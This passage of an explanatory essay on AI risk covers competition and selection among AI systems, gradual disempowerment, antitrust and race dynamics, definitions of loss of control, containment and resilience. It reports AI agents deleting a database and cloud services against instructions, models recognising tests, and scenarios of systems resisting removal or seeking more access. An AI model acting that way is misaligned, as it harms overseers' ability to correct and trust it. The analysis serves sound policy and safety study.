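| New rules halve the advantage | 1% | 5% | 94 |
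| Both | 0.1% | 5% | 142 |

Cutting the selfish type's starting share tenfold delays its takeover by 24 rounds, while halving its advantage delays it by 46. To match the longer delay, alignment research would have to cut the starting share to about one system in 7,900, and the selfish type would still eventually take over.

Nobody knows which of the two changes would take more resources, so this comparison doesn't show that competition policy is the better investment. The changes also reinforce each other. Once the advantage is halved, the same tenfold cut delays the outcome by 47 rounds instead of 24. The value of a delay depends on how long a round lasts. If a round is the year between major releases, 24 rounds add 24 years. Hendrycks thought that several AI generations might one day pass within minutes, in which case the delay would end almost immediately.

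The example assumes that alignment changes only the starting share, that copies are always the same type as the original, that some selfish systems always exist at the start, and that the advantage never changes. Dropping some of these assumptions makes alignment much more valuable.

The starting share is the least realistic assumption. If researchers made trustworthy systems as cheap and capable as the others, the growth advantage would fall to zero and the share of selfish systems would stay at 1 per cent. If customers also preferred trustworthy systems, that share would shrink. Lowering the alignment tax, the extra cost of safe systems, therefore has the same effect as a rule against unsafe ones.

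Alignment could also remove the selfish type completely, and its growth advantage would then not matter as long as the other systems stayed as they are. Suppose instead that one in a thousand of them turns selfish each round, perhaps because a customer modifies it carelessly. Even starting from none, the selfish type would make up half of the total after about 48 rounds. Alignment is therefore much more valuable if it survives modification than if it holds only at release.

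Finally, people might respond by removing the advantage. Suppose a law that removes it takes 40 rounds to pass and can work only if the selfish share is still below 10 per cent. With no intervention, the share passes 10 per cent after about 25 rounds, so the law comes too late. With the lower starting share, it reaches that level after about 49 rounds, so the law passes in time.

### Gradual disempowerment

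*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence step by step even if each AI system did its job as specified. The paper uses "alignment" in a stronger sense than usual, to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and applies it to economies, cultures and states as well as to AI.

On this account, these large systems serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work, which gives institutions a reason to keep people fed, educated and fairly content. If AI does the work instead, the second reason disappears and deliberate steering becomes harder. Competition keeps the replacement going, because those who refuse to replace people lose out to those who do.

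Companies make coffee for ordinary people because those people have money, which most of them earn by working. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US national output for over a century. A company that insisted on human approval for every investment would be slower than its rivals. Companies also face minimum wages and payroll taxes when they employ people, but not when they use AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues thought people might remain rich while their share of economic influence shrank. In a worse case, AI-run industries would outbid people for land and energy.

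In culture, harmful ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI could remove that limit by producing and spreading ideas itself. One small early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users shared the conversations online, the text entered training data, and models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

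Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expected something similar from a state that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing. They thought military rivalry would push states in this direction.

Kulveit and colleagues argued that taxing AI to give everyone an income would shift the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They therefore proposed measures for several systems at once.

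| Aim | Proposed measures | Limits they acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Measure human influence | Track AI's share of national output, of major corporate decisions and of popular culture | There is little to compare a whole society against |
| Limit AI's influence | Require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, tax AI revenue, encourage norms that favour human agency | Companies gain by evading the rules, and countries that act alone may fall behind |
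| Strengthen human influence | Make democracy faster and more representative, require understandable AI output, give people AI delegates, improve forecasting and bargaining tools | More direct control over the state could expose it to harmful cultural change |
| Align whole societies of people and AI | Fund basic research on what they call ecosystem alignment | Nobody has a compelling picture of the goal |

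They regarded limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and wrote that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Ordinary alignment still matters for the interventions on this list, because an AI delegate is useful only if it faithfully represents the person it speaks for.

Most of the case rests on historical analogy. Oil states are useful evidence that governments change when they stop needing taxpayers, but they still rely on human soldiers and officials. The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly every role, which no earlier technology has done.

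### Two opposed kinds of competition policy

Antitrust law preserves the rivalry that an agreement to restrain a race would reduce, even though competition policy looks like the remedy when the problem is competitive pressure.

Hendrycks imagines a laboratory called OpenMind that invents human-level AI and dominates the market as Google dominates search. Its trustworthy researchers shape nearly every advanced system, so there is little variation for selection to act on. Hendrycks thought this scenario highly improbable. An antitrust lawyer might consider the same dominance a reason to break the company up. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* expresses concern that a handful of companies control the most advanced models, but argues that a country need not choose between competition and safety.

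Whether antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety depends on what the companies want to do together. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), US law generally prohibits some agreements outright, including those between rivals on prices or output, but it doesn't treat every collaboration as anticompetitive. Agreeing to release new models more slowly is much closer to an agreement on output than testing a rival's model for dangerous behaviour is.

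Legal uncertainty seems to be the main obstacle to joint testing and information sharing. Just Security, a legal publication, reported that the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. The International Center for Law & Economics cited two examples. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only models they had already released. By April 2026, they and Google were sharing information about outsiders' attempts to replicate their models, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share.

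The companies went ahead in both cases, which suggests that legal doubt narrows cooperation more than it prevents it. Much of the testimony also comes from companies that would benefit from legal protection. Clearer guidance would be an easy way to find out how much of the problem is real. The US antitrust agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to create safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted a strong American AI industry but no unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

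Slowing down together is a harder case. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four paying subscribers had sued the companies, arguing that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers accepted that any company may slow down by itself and objected only to an agreement.

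The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company wouldn't wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

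Both sides could be right, since the same agreement might both reduce the pressure to cut corners and protect the companies that sign it. The selection argument gives a reason to prefer a government rule to a private pact, because if four companies hold back and a fifth doesn't, the fifth keeps its growth advantage. A rule that binds every developer would address this problem without requiring any company to make a deal with its rivals.

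### The case against racing

A national rule does not stop countries from competing with each other. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticises the view that a country such as the United States should try to build AGI first. Supporters of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the logic of racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing scores higher whatever the other country does, so both race and get 2 points each instead of the 3 they would have had if neither raced.

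They then argued that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, and cut the payoff from 2 points to 1 when both sides race. That alone doesn't remove the temptation to race, because 1 is still better than 0. Their argument also depends on winning being worth less than supporters think, and on one country's restraint being able to influence the other's. They doubted that a small lead would bring domination, since a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it.

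Suppose these doubts reduce the prize for racing alone from 4 points to 2. Holding back then becomes the best response to a rival that holds back, though racing is still the best response to a rival that races. The two countries would have good reason to cooperate if each could trust the other, which makes inspections and other ways of verifying restraint more valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mentioned that some outcomes of a race, such as human extinction, might be worse than losing it. If a race were dangerous enough, holding back would be the best response even to a rival that was certain to race.

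They listed five catastrophic dangers, and technical alignment by itself removes only the first:

- Misaligned AGI takes over.
- Someone uses aligned AGI to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from building AGI.
- Repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand power to AI systems that do what they are told.

Supporters of racing reply that alignment researchers need advanced models to study, and that such models could do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum granted that this might help with technical problems but argued that treaties and legislation don't speed up in the same way. They added that a race weakens alignment research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. And a test that shows a model to be dangerous is of little use to a developer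 who can't stop without falling behind.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warned in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that joins an AI race could be overtaken, provoke a war, or help create AI that nobody controls. They rejected the argument that the United States should build a lead and then use it to work on safety. That plan assumes that China wouldn't attack first and that the United States would use its lead this way.

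Rendall and his co-authors also doubted that China is racing towards superintelligence. They saw less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public statements or behaviour that clearly showed it was racing. This is a good reason not to treat a race as a fact, though public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme. They were also cautious about remedies, because a moratorium would need intrusive monitoring and better algorithms might eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They thought joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious agreements failed.

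### Whether gradual disempowerment needs misaligned AI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treated the gradual transfer of power as a danger that would remain even if AI were aligned. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, is sceptical. In rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he argued that the most convincing versions of their story either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. He hadn't heard a version that avoided both and was about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a human coup aided by AI.

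Davidson pointed out that people who lose their wages don't necessarily lose their income, because somebody owns the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because anyone can copy them, and governments can tax what remains. Most of the wealth would still belong to people, though possibly to a small minority of them.

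Jan Kulveit replied that owners might struggle to keep their share of such a fast-changing economy, and that property rights depend on a state willing to enforce them. Davidson answered that property rights already depend on the state. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud responded that workers who lose their savings can earn more, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. He added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another participant noted that AI systems face at least as many restrictions on investing. These replies better explain how most people could lose out than why the richest would.

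On culture, Davidson expected people with money to keep paying for ideas and entertainment that served them. Kulveit objected that culture shapes what people want. He said anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who have almost no economic power, influence right-wing debate in the United States and even what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his power and influence, and that an idea that made people much less effective wouldn't spread well. The example shows that wealth doesn't protect people from bad ideas. But if such ideas also reduce people's power, those who resist them should gain influence, which could leave some humans in charge.

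Davidson found the political part of the story hardest to believe, because the leading governments and AI companies answer to perhaps a few dozen people, who could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Kulveit doubted that such people are really in charge. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has little say in how the government spends it. An AI system that serves an institution might likewise leave its human leaders with only formal power. A critic replied that English kings lost their power through rebellion, execution and the threat of more, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss.

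David Krueger, another co-author, suggested one way leaders might knowingly give up control. A ruler could accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for ceding control to an AI system afterwards. Once some rulers took such deals, others would have to follow or fall behind. Davidson answered that this still seemed to involve misaligned AI, since if AI were aligned, the ruler could hand over control to a system that represented the ruler's interests. Krueger disagreed, arguing that people who care mainly about the short term would make such trade-offs even if they had a better option.

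The most practical disagreement is about timing. Davidson thought much of the work could wait because a gradual process, unlike a coup or a sudden takeover, would give people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. Kulveit and colleagues' paper gives a reason to start earlier. By the time the damage is obvious, companies that profit from replacing people may have enough political and cultural influence to block a response. This favours measures that are easy to introduce now but would be hard to introduce later, such as tracking how many decisions AI makes and restricting its right to own property.

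### What "aligned" means in this dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit said his argument holds if an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He accepted that gradual disempowerment would depend on misalignment if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson often meant something in between, which was AI that tells people the truth and represents their interests. An AI adviser that earns its client good returns but tells them only what they want to hear about where society is heading could be aligned by Kulveit's definition and misaligned by Davidson's.

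Davidson said that even on Kulveit's definition he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. Another participant pointed out that AI aligned well enough to fit that definition presumably wouldn't seek power against its developer's wishes either, so the comparison is strange. Davidson's clearer claim was a guess that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Krueger objected that a danger can deserve attention even if it is less likely than the worst ones.

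The remaining disagreement is mostly about facts: whether owners would keep real control of their wealth, how far AI-made culture would change what they want, and whether a small elite could coordinate in time. When Davidson tried to build the best case for the other side, he found it more convincing than he had expected. In that scenario, companies know how to make truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and eventually their own staff have no truthful AI to consult either.

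Krueger's main worry falls between the two camps. He expects safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, so that competition stops companies from using an alignment method they already have. Davidson would call the resulting systems misaligned, while Krueger blames the competition. They could agree on everything that happens and still recommend different interventions. More alignment research would help only if it made the safe method cheaper or better, whereas a rule requiring everyone to use that method could work without improving it.

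An exemption that let the largest developers slow down together would reduce the pressure on them to cut corners. But if it also kept smaller rivals from catching up, it would increase the chance of Davidson's other possibility, that a few humans hold all the power.

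## Framing the risk as humans losing control

Framing the risk as humans losing control focuses on an outcome in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. A bad goal, a software fault or a commercial race could cause it. Davidson and Krueger could disagree about whether to blame misaligned AI or competition for the same disaster, but someone who uses this framing can worry about the disaster without settling that dispute.

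Someone could also cause a loss of control on purpose. Casper and Mindermann note that people might deliberately release highly autonomous AI systems. Bengio and colleagues add that someone might instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think humans should have less of it. Some people who grow attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions. Nobody knows how common such motives are.

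### Why people who disagree about causes both want limits

Suppose two funders agree on the total risk, but Anna attributes 90 per cent of it to hidden goals and 10 per cent to accidents, while Ben reverses the shares. An alignment method that halves the risk from hidden goals removes 45 per cent of the total by Anna's estimate but only 5 per cent by Ben's. Limiting what AI systems can access might halve both kinds of risk, in which case the two funders would value it equally.

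Limits probably work better against accidents than against a capable system that is trying to get around them. If the limits stop half of the accidents but only a tenth of the deliberate attempts, they remove 14 per cent of the risk by Anna's estimate and 46 per cent by Ben's. Both funders would still want the limits, but they could disagree a lot about how much to pay.

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider a catastrophe implausible because they believe monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. These sceptics also have a reason to want that monitoring to exist and to work.

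The framing isn't completely neutral about causes, however. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's control, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. Containment mainly addresses active loss. It does little when a manager could overrule an AI system but never does, a case closer to gradual disempowerment.

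### What counts as losing control

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has one of the broadest definitions of loss of control: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss doesn't have to be lasting or expensive. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained that the code is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

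The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control more narrowly than the code's safety chapter does. The 2025 edition required AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a difficult but possible recovery would count. The 2026 edition resolves this by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts incidents by whether recovery is costly or impossible, and notes that a permanent loss of control would not always mean extinction.

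Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the code with the 2025 edition and proposed new categories. They call minor failures "deviations" and don't count them as loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The table applies these definitions to four events. Stix and colleagues discuss the first, a real case, and the second, a published scenario.

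| Event | EU code, read literally | International report, 2026 | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding system wipes a company's database against instructions, but people easily regain control | Yes | No | Deviation |
| A system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, and recovery is slow | Yes | Yes | Bounded |
| A system that nobody can stop causes human extinction | Yes | Yes | Strict |
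| A dictator rules through AI systems that obey every order | No | No | No |

Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters meant to include the wiped database. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Stix and colleagues also worry that calling every mishap a loss of control would make people sceptical of the larger danger.

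All these definitions concern whether humans control AI, so they leave out the danger that a dictator or a small group controls everyone else. A government that adopted one of them as its whole account of AI risk could overlook the concentration of power that worried Davidson.

### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues place events on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting any process it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones back up.

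To see where published scenarios fall on these axes, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to about $550 trillion, and they converted each into a score:

Score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The scale is logarithmic, so each doubling of the cost adds about two points. Stix and colleagues drew the line between deviation and loss of control at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. They took this figure from a 2011 US government assessment of national threats and adjusted it for inflation. All 12 scenarios were above the line, and the least costly scored 71 points. Eight were bounded and the other four, all about human extinction, were strict.

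This supports their claim that researchers who write about loss of control usually mean something much worse than a deleted database. It is weak evidence of which events are likely, since people have more reason to write about disasters than nuisances.

Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario has equal scores on both axes. The graph therefore can't show a severe but brief event or a mild but permanent one. They list such cases as a topic for future research, and they left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain. The distinction is still useful for choosing interventions, because backups and emergency plans make an event less persistent, while keeping AI away from hospitals and power stations makes it less severe.

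### Limiting what AI systems can reach

Researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, or on how strong those abilities would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend intervening at three points in a system's surroundings, which people can change today.

- **Deployment context** is the combination of a task and a setting. Using the system to summarise old sales reports carries little risk, while letting it run every delivery in the city carries much more. The supermarkets should ask whether a failure could spread to other systems, such as payments or hospital kitchens.
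- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to the system, such as email, a bank account or the warehouse software. It should have only those it needs for the task.
- **Permissions** are what the system is authorised to do with its affordances. It might be able to read suppliers' contracts but not to cancel them.

Stix and colleagues regard critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as high-stakes settings. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

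The supermarkets can do all of this without knowing anything about the system's goals, but the limits also block some useful actions. For example, a system that can't cancel contracts can't drop a supplier whose food is contaminated. Bengio and colleagues warn that restricting AI in critical settings may reduce its benefits, and that competition pressures companies to loosen costly safeguards. Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to grow as AI becomes more useful. They also think future systems might persuade people to give them more access.

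Another weakness of oversight is that people don't always check. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

A marketing failure at Starbucks Korea shows how this can happen in a company. In May 2026 the company advertised a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the democracy movement. Its investigation traced the slogan to a generative AI tool. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process. Some had signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval, so the formal right to reject it was of little use.

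### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues think loss of control should be defined as losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. Most definitions instead refer to losing control of AI. They define control as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do, and nobody who plays a lottery fairly controls whether they win.

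On this account, control has four requirements. The city's food supply can illustrate all of them.

The city council must be able to set its own goals and change them. It might aim for cheap, varied food in a normal year, but settle for enough calories for everyone in a drought. AI could help by forecasting the drought early. But if the council has paid for an expensive system designed to minimise cost, it may be reluctant or unable to change goals. Chin and colleagues also warn that AI advisers tend to favour goals that are easy to measure. A council that adopts their plans uncritically could end up with low prices but no food reserves.

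Control requires a working control loop, in which someone or something repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do, and acts. The council needs to know how much food is in the shops, work out where to send more, and get the trucks there in time. Each step can fail. If the council measures demand only through a shopping app, it will miss many older residents who don't use one. Officials may also fail to agree on a response, or the food may arrive a week late.

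The system must have enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs it. Chin and colleagues call this "requisite variety", a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A city with full warehouses might not open them because its rules require a signature from an official who is on holiday. AI can both make disturbances larger and reduce people's capacity to deal with them. For example, courts now have to deal with fake evidence that is easy to generate but hard to check, and a food distributor could similarly face large numbers of fake orders.

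**Aligned subgoals.** The parts of the system must not work against the whole. The council wants large reserves, while each supermarket wants to keep little stock because storage costs money. Better AI could make such conflicts worse. If every supermarket had an AI buyer that faithfully served its owner, the buyers might all hoard rice at the first sign of a shortage. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs probably did what their owners had told them to do, but reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million.

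Keeping control over an AI system can conflict with keeping control over what it manages. If a delivery company made its drivers ask permission before every change of route, they would stick to its plans but be slow to get around a flooded road. Similarly, tight restrictions on an AI system that manages the food supply can slow its response to disruptions, leaving people with less control over whether food arrives.

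Control also comes in degrees and at different levels. If the shops run out of bread but still have rice, the council has failed at a minor goal but is still feeding people. Chin and colleagues therefore insist on asking who has lost control of what.

### From restraining AI to preserving human capacity

Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. According to Chin and colleagues, an AI agent accidentally deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud computing service in December 2025, causing a regional outage of more than 13 hours. Customers lost the use of services they relied on, even though the agent didn't take over anything.

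This changes priorities. Suppose the city eats 1,000 tonnes of food a day, local shops hold 3,000 tonnes in reserve, and the AI system that schedules all deliveries stops working. If experienced staff can still organise deliveries of 700 tonnes a day by hand, the city falls 300 tonnes short each day and the reserve lasts ten days. If the supermarkets have dismissed most of those staff and the rest can manage only 200 tonnes a day, the shortfall is 800 tonnes a day and the reserve lasts less than four days.

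Aligning the system better wouldn't have helped, because its goals were not the problem. The city could keep and train the staff, or increase its reserve to 8,000 tonnes, which would also last ten days with the smaller workforce.

Containment could achieve the same result. Suppose the city had split deliveries equally between two AI systems that couldn't affect each other. If one failed, the other would still deliver 500 tonnes a day and the small workforce would deliver 200, so the reserve would again last ten days. This works only if the two systems don't share a fault. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the language model services that businesses bought through APIs, so two systems from different vendors might well run on the same model.

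Some experiments support the claim that people lose abilities when they hand work to AI. In randomised trials described by Chin and colleagues, people practised fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. When the researchers took the assistant away without warning, those who had used it solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for those who had never had it. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower after several months of using it. These results show that individuals can do worse when they lose AI help, but not that organisations lose the ability to recover.

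Klarna is a more direct but less rigorous example. It reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. It later admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. Klarna could rehire because there were still people to hire, but a city that had automated dispatching might not be able to if its last experienced dispatchers had retired ten years earlier.

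Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps. If a system does worse than the staff it replaced, they say the organisation should "demote" it to its previous role. The organisation should also keep a fallback in case it has to stop using the system. They would let AI help set routine goals, which people can check quickly, but restrict it to an advisory role on long-term strategy. They also suggest public education about AI, modelled on Australia's campaign about the dangers of sun exposure.

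This approach has two limits. First, the definition is so broad that a skidding truck counts as a loss of control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long existed. A funder using it would still need something like severity and persistence to decide which losses deserve money. Second, resilience may not be enough against the most capable AI. Chin and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI creates disturbances that no human system can handle. Ten days of food would help little against a system that could also prevent the next harvest, so someone who thinks this likely should still put restraint first.

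### Whether containment only buys time

An AI system with dangerous goals keeps them while it is contained, and people may grant it more access once it has behaved well for a few years. Stix and colleagues largely accept that their own proposals have this limitation. They expect economic and military pressure to create what they call a state of vulnerability, in which an AI system has, or could get, everything it would need to cause a loss of control. Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then set off a disaster. They argue that a disaster would happen sooner or later unless the chance of such a trigger were zero, and that people can at best hold it off without removing the danger.

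The arithmetic is less gloomy than that. If the chance of a disaster is *p* each year, the chance of at least one within *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the annual chance of a disaster is 1 per cent, a disaster becomes more likely than not after 69 years. Halving the annual chance postpones that point to about 138 years. But a disaster is not inevitable if the risk keeps falling fast enough. If containment holds the risk at 1 per cent in the first year and researchers then halve it every year, the chance that a disaster ever happens is only about 2 per cent.

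Buying time is therefore worthwhile if people use it to make AI safer or society more resilient. It may also be unavoidable because, as Stix and colleagues point out, even perfectly aligned systems could malfunction. When users asked some early GPT models about a certain rare string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. That was harmless in a chatbot, but a similar fault could be serious in a system that dispatches food or ambulances. This is a reason to limit what such systems can access even if researchers solve alignment.

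The objection is stronger if containment makes people careless. Suppose it halves the danger of each AI system, but companies feel so reassured that they deploy three times as many. The total danger then rises by half. Oversight could also become less effective while people's confidence in it stays the same. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become harder to evaluate, partly because they now regularly recognise when they are being tested. One remedy is to make a system's permissions expire unless its operator can show that the safeguards still work. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend reassessing the limits at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

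### Whether humans should have this control

Another objection is that control over AI isn't always good. Chin and colleagues describe a 2022 argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm that people usually admire self-control but condemn control over others, as in slavery. Control can be direct or indirect, and more or less robust. Some forms of control over AI might therefore be wrong, and losing them wouldn't necessarily be bad.

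The comparison with slavery matters most if AI systems have interests of their own, which is disputed. Even if they do, the comparison counts more against some kinds of control than others. Societies don't let private citizens own nuclear weapons, and few people would call that slavery. Keeping an AI system out of a power grid is closer to this kind of limit than to owning the system. In a 2023 reply to Nyholm, Vacek argued that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. Chin and colleagues go further and say that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI at all, as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep.

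Misuse is the more pressing worry, because it doesn't depend on whether AI systems have interests. A government that can direct every AI system in a country can use them against its citizens. Chin and colleagues describe elections as a way for people to keep a government's goals aligned with their own, and restrictions on free speech as a way for a government to align people's goals with its own. AI could help those in power strengthen their control at everyone else's expense. If a government directs all of a country's AI systems, making AI more controllable could make most people there less free.

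The power to stop an AI system should be treated differently from the power to give it any order, because it is usually less dangerous. It can still be abused. A mayor who can halt an AI system's food deliveries, for example, could starve a district that voted for somebody else. The city could require the council and a court to agree before anyone stops the deliveries or removes the system's limits. That would make abuse harder but also slow the response to a real emergency.

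## Framings that divide the risks in other ways

A government could use obedient AI systems against its own citizens. The definitions of loss of control leave this case out, and the other two framings don't fit it well either, because the systems have no unintended goals and the government may have no competitor. Since a harm this serious can fall outside all three framings, they can't be the only useful ways to describe the danger. Other writers have divided the risks by who is at fault, who is seizing power, how a catastrophe builds up, or how closely AI resembles earlier technologies.

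### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 analysts usually sorted AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses a system unethically. People who worry about accidents tend to want better engineering, such as systems that are easier to interpret. People who worry about misuse want to keep dangerous tools from the wrong users, perhaps by reviewing AI research before publication. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both groups concentrate on the last step before the harm. The paper added a structural perspective, which examines how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect the technology they build.

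Their historical example was the First World War. Europe's trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but some historians think the railways helped cause the war, because the timetables interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This put pressure even on governments that only wanted to defend themselves.

Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Stricter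 liability might have helped prevent the crash, but better cameras wouldn't have.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 65 per cent. Making one company completely safe lowers that chance only to about 61 per cent, while a rule that halves every company's risk lowers it to about 40 per cent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted historians and social scientists to help with more work on norms and institutions that change many people's behaviour at once. They cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can sometimes do this.

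*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, however, describes structure as a perspective that people can take on any risk, rather than a separate category. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and partly a result of bad incentives. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk than to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural. This complicates Google DeepMind's decision to leave structural risks out of its safety strategy, because commercial pressure could also cause the accidents that the strategy is meant to prevent.

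### The dispute over the word "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), David Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable, when it would come from an obvious risk that people hadn't taken seriously enough. He thought their good intentions would not excuse them.

Rohin Shah replied that when a company's product fails, people who call the failure an accident usually still blame somebody, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. To him, it was "structural" that suggested nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point about rhetoric, but he worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. A regulator could act on both points by fining the company and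 changing the rules under which it competes.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the distinction for a different reason. He had found that newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone often assume that some villain would have to want this, so he needed a word for the case in which the people who switched the system on didn't want it. He also noted that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame.

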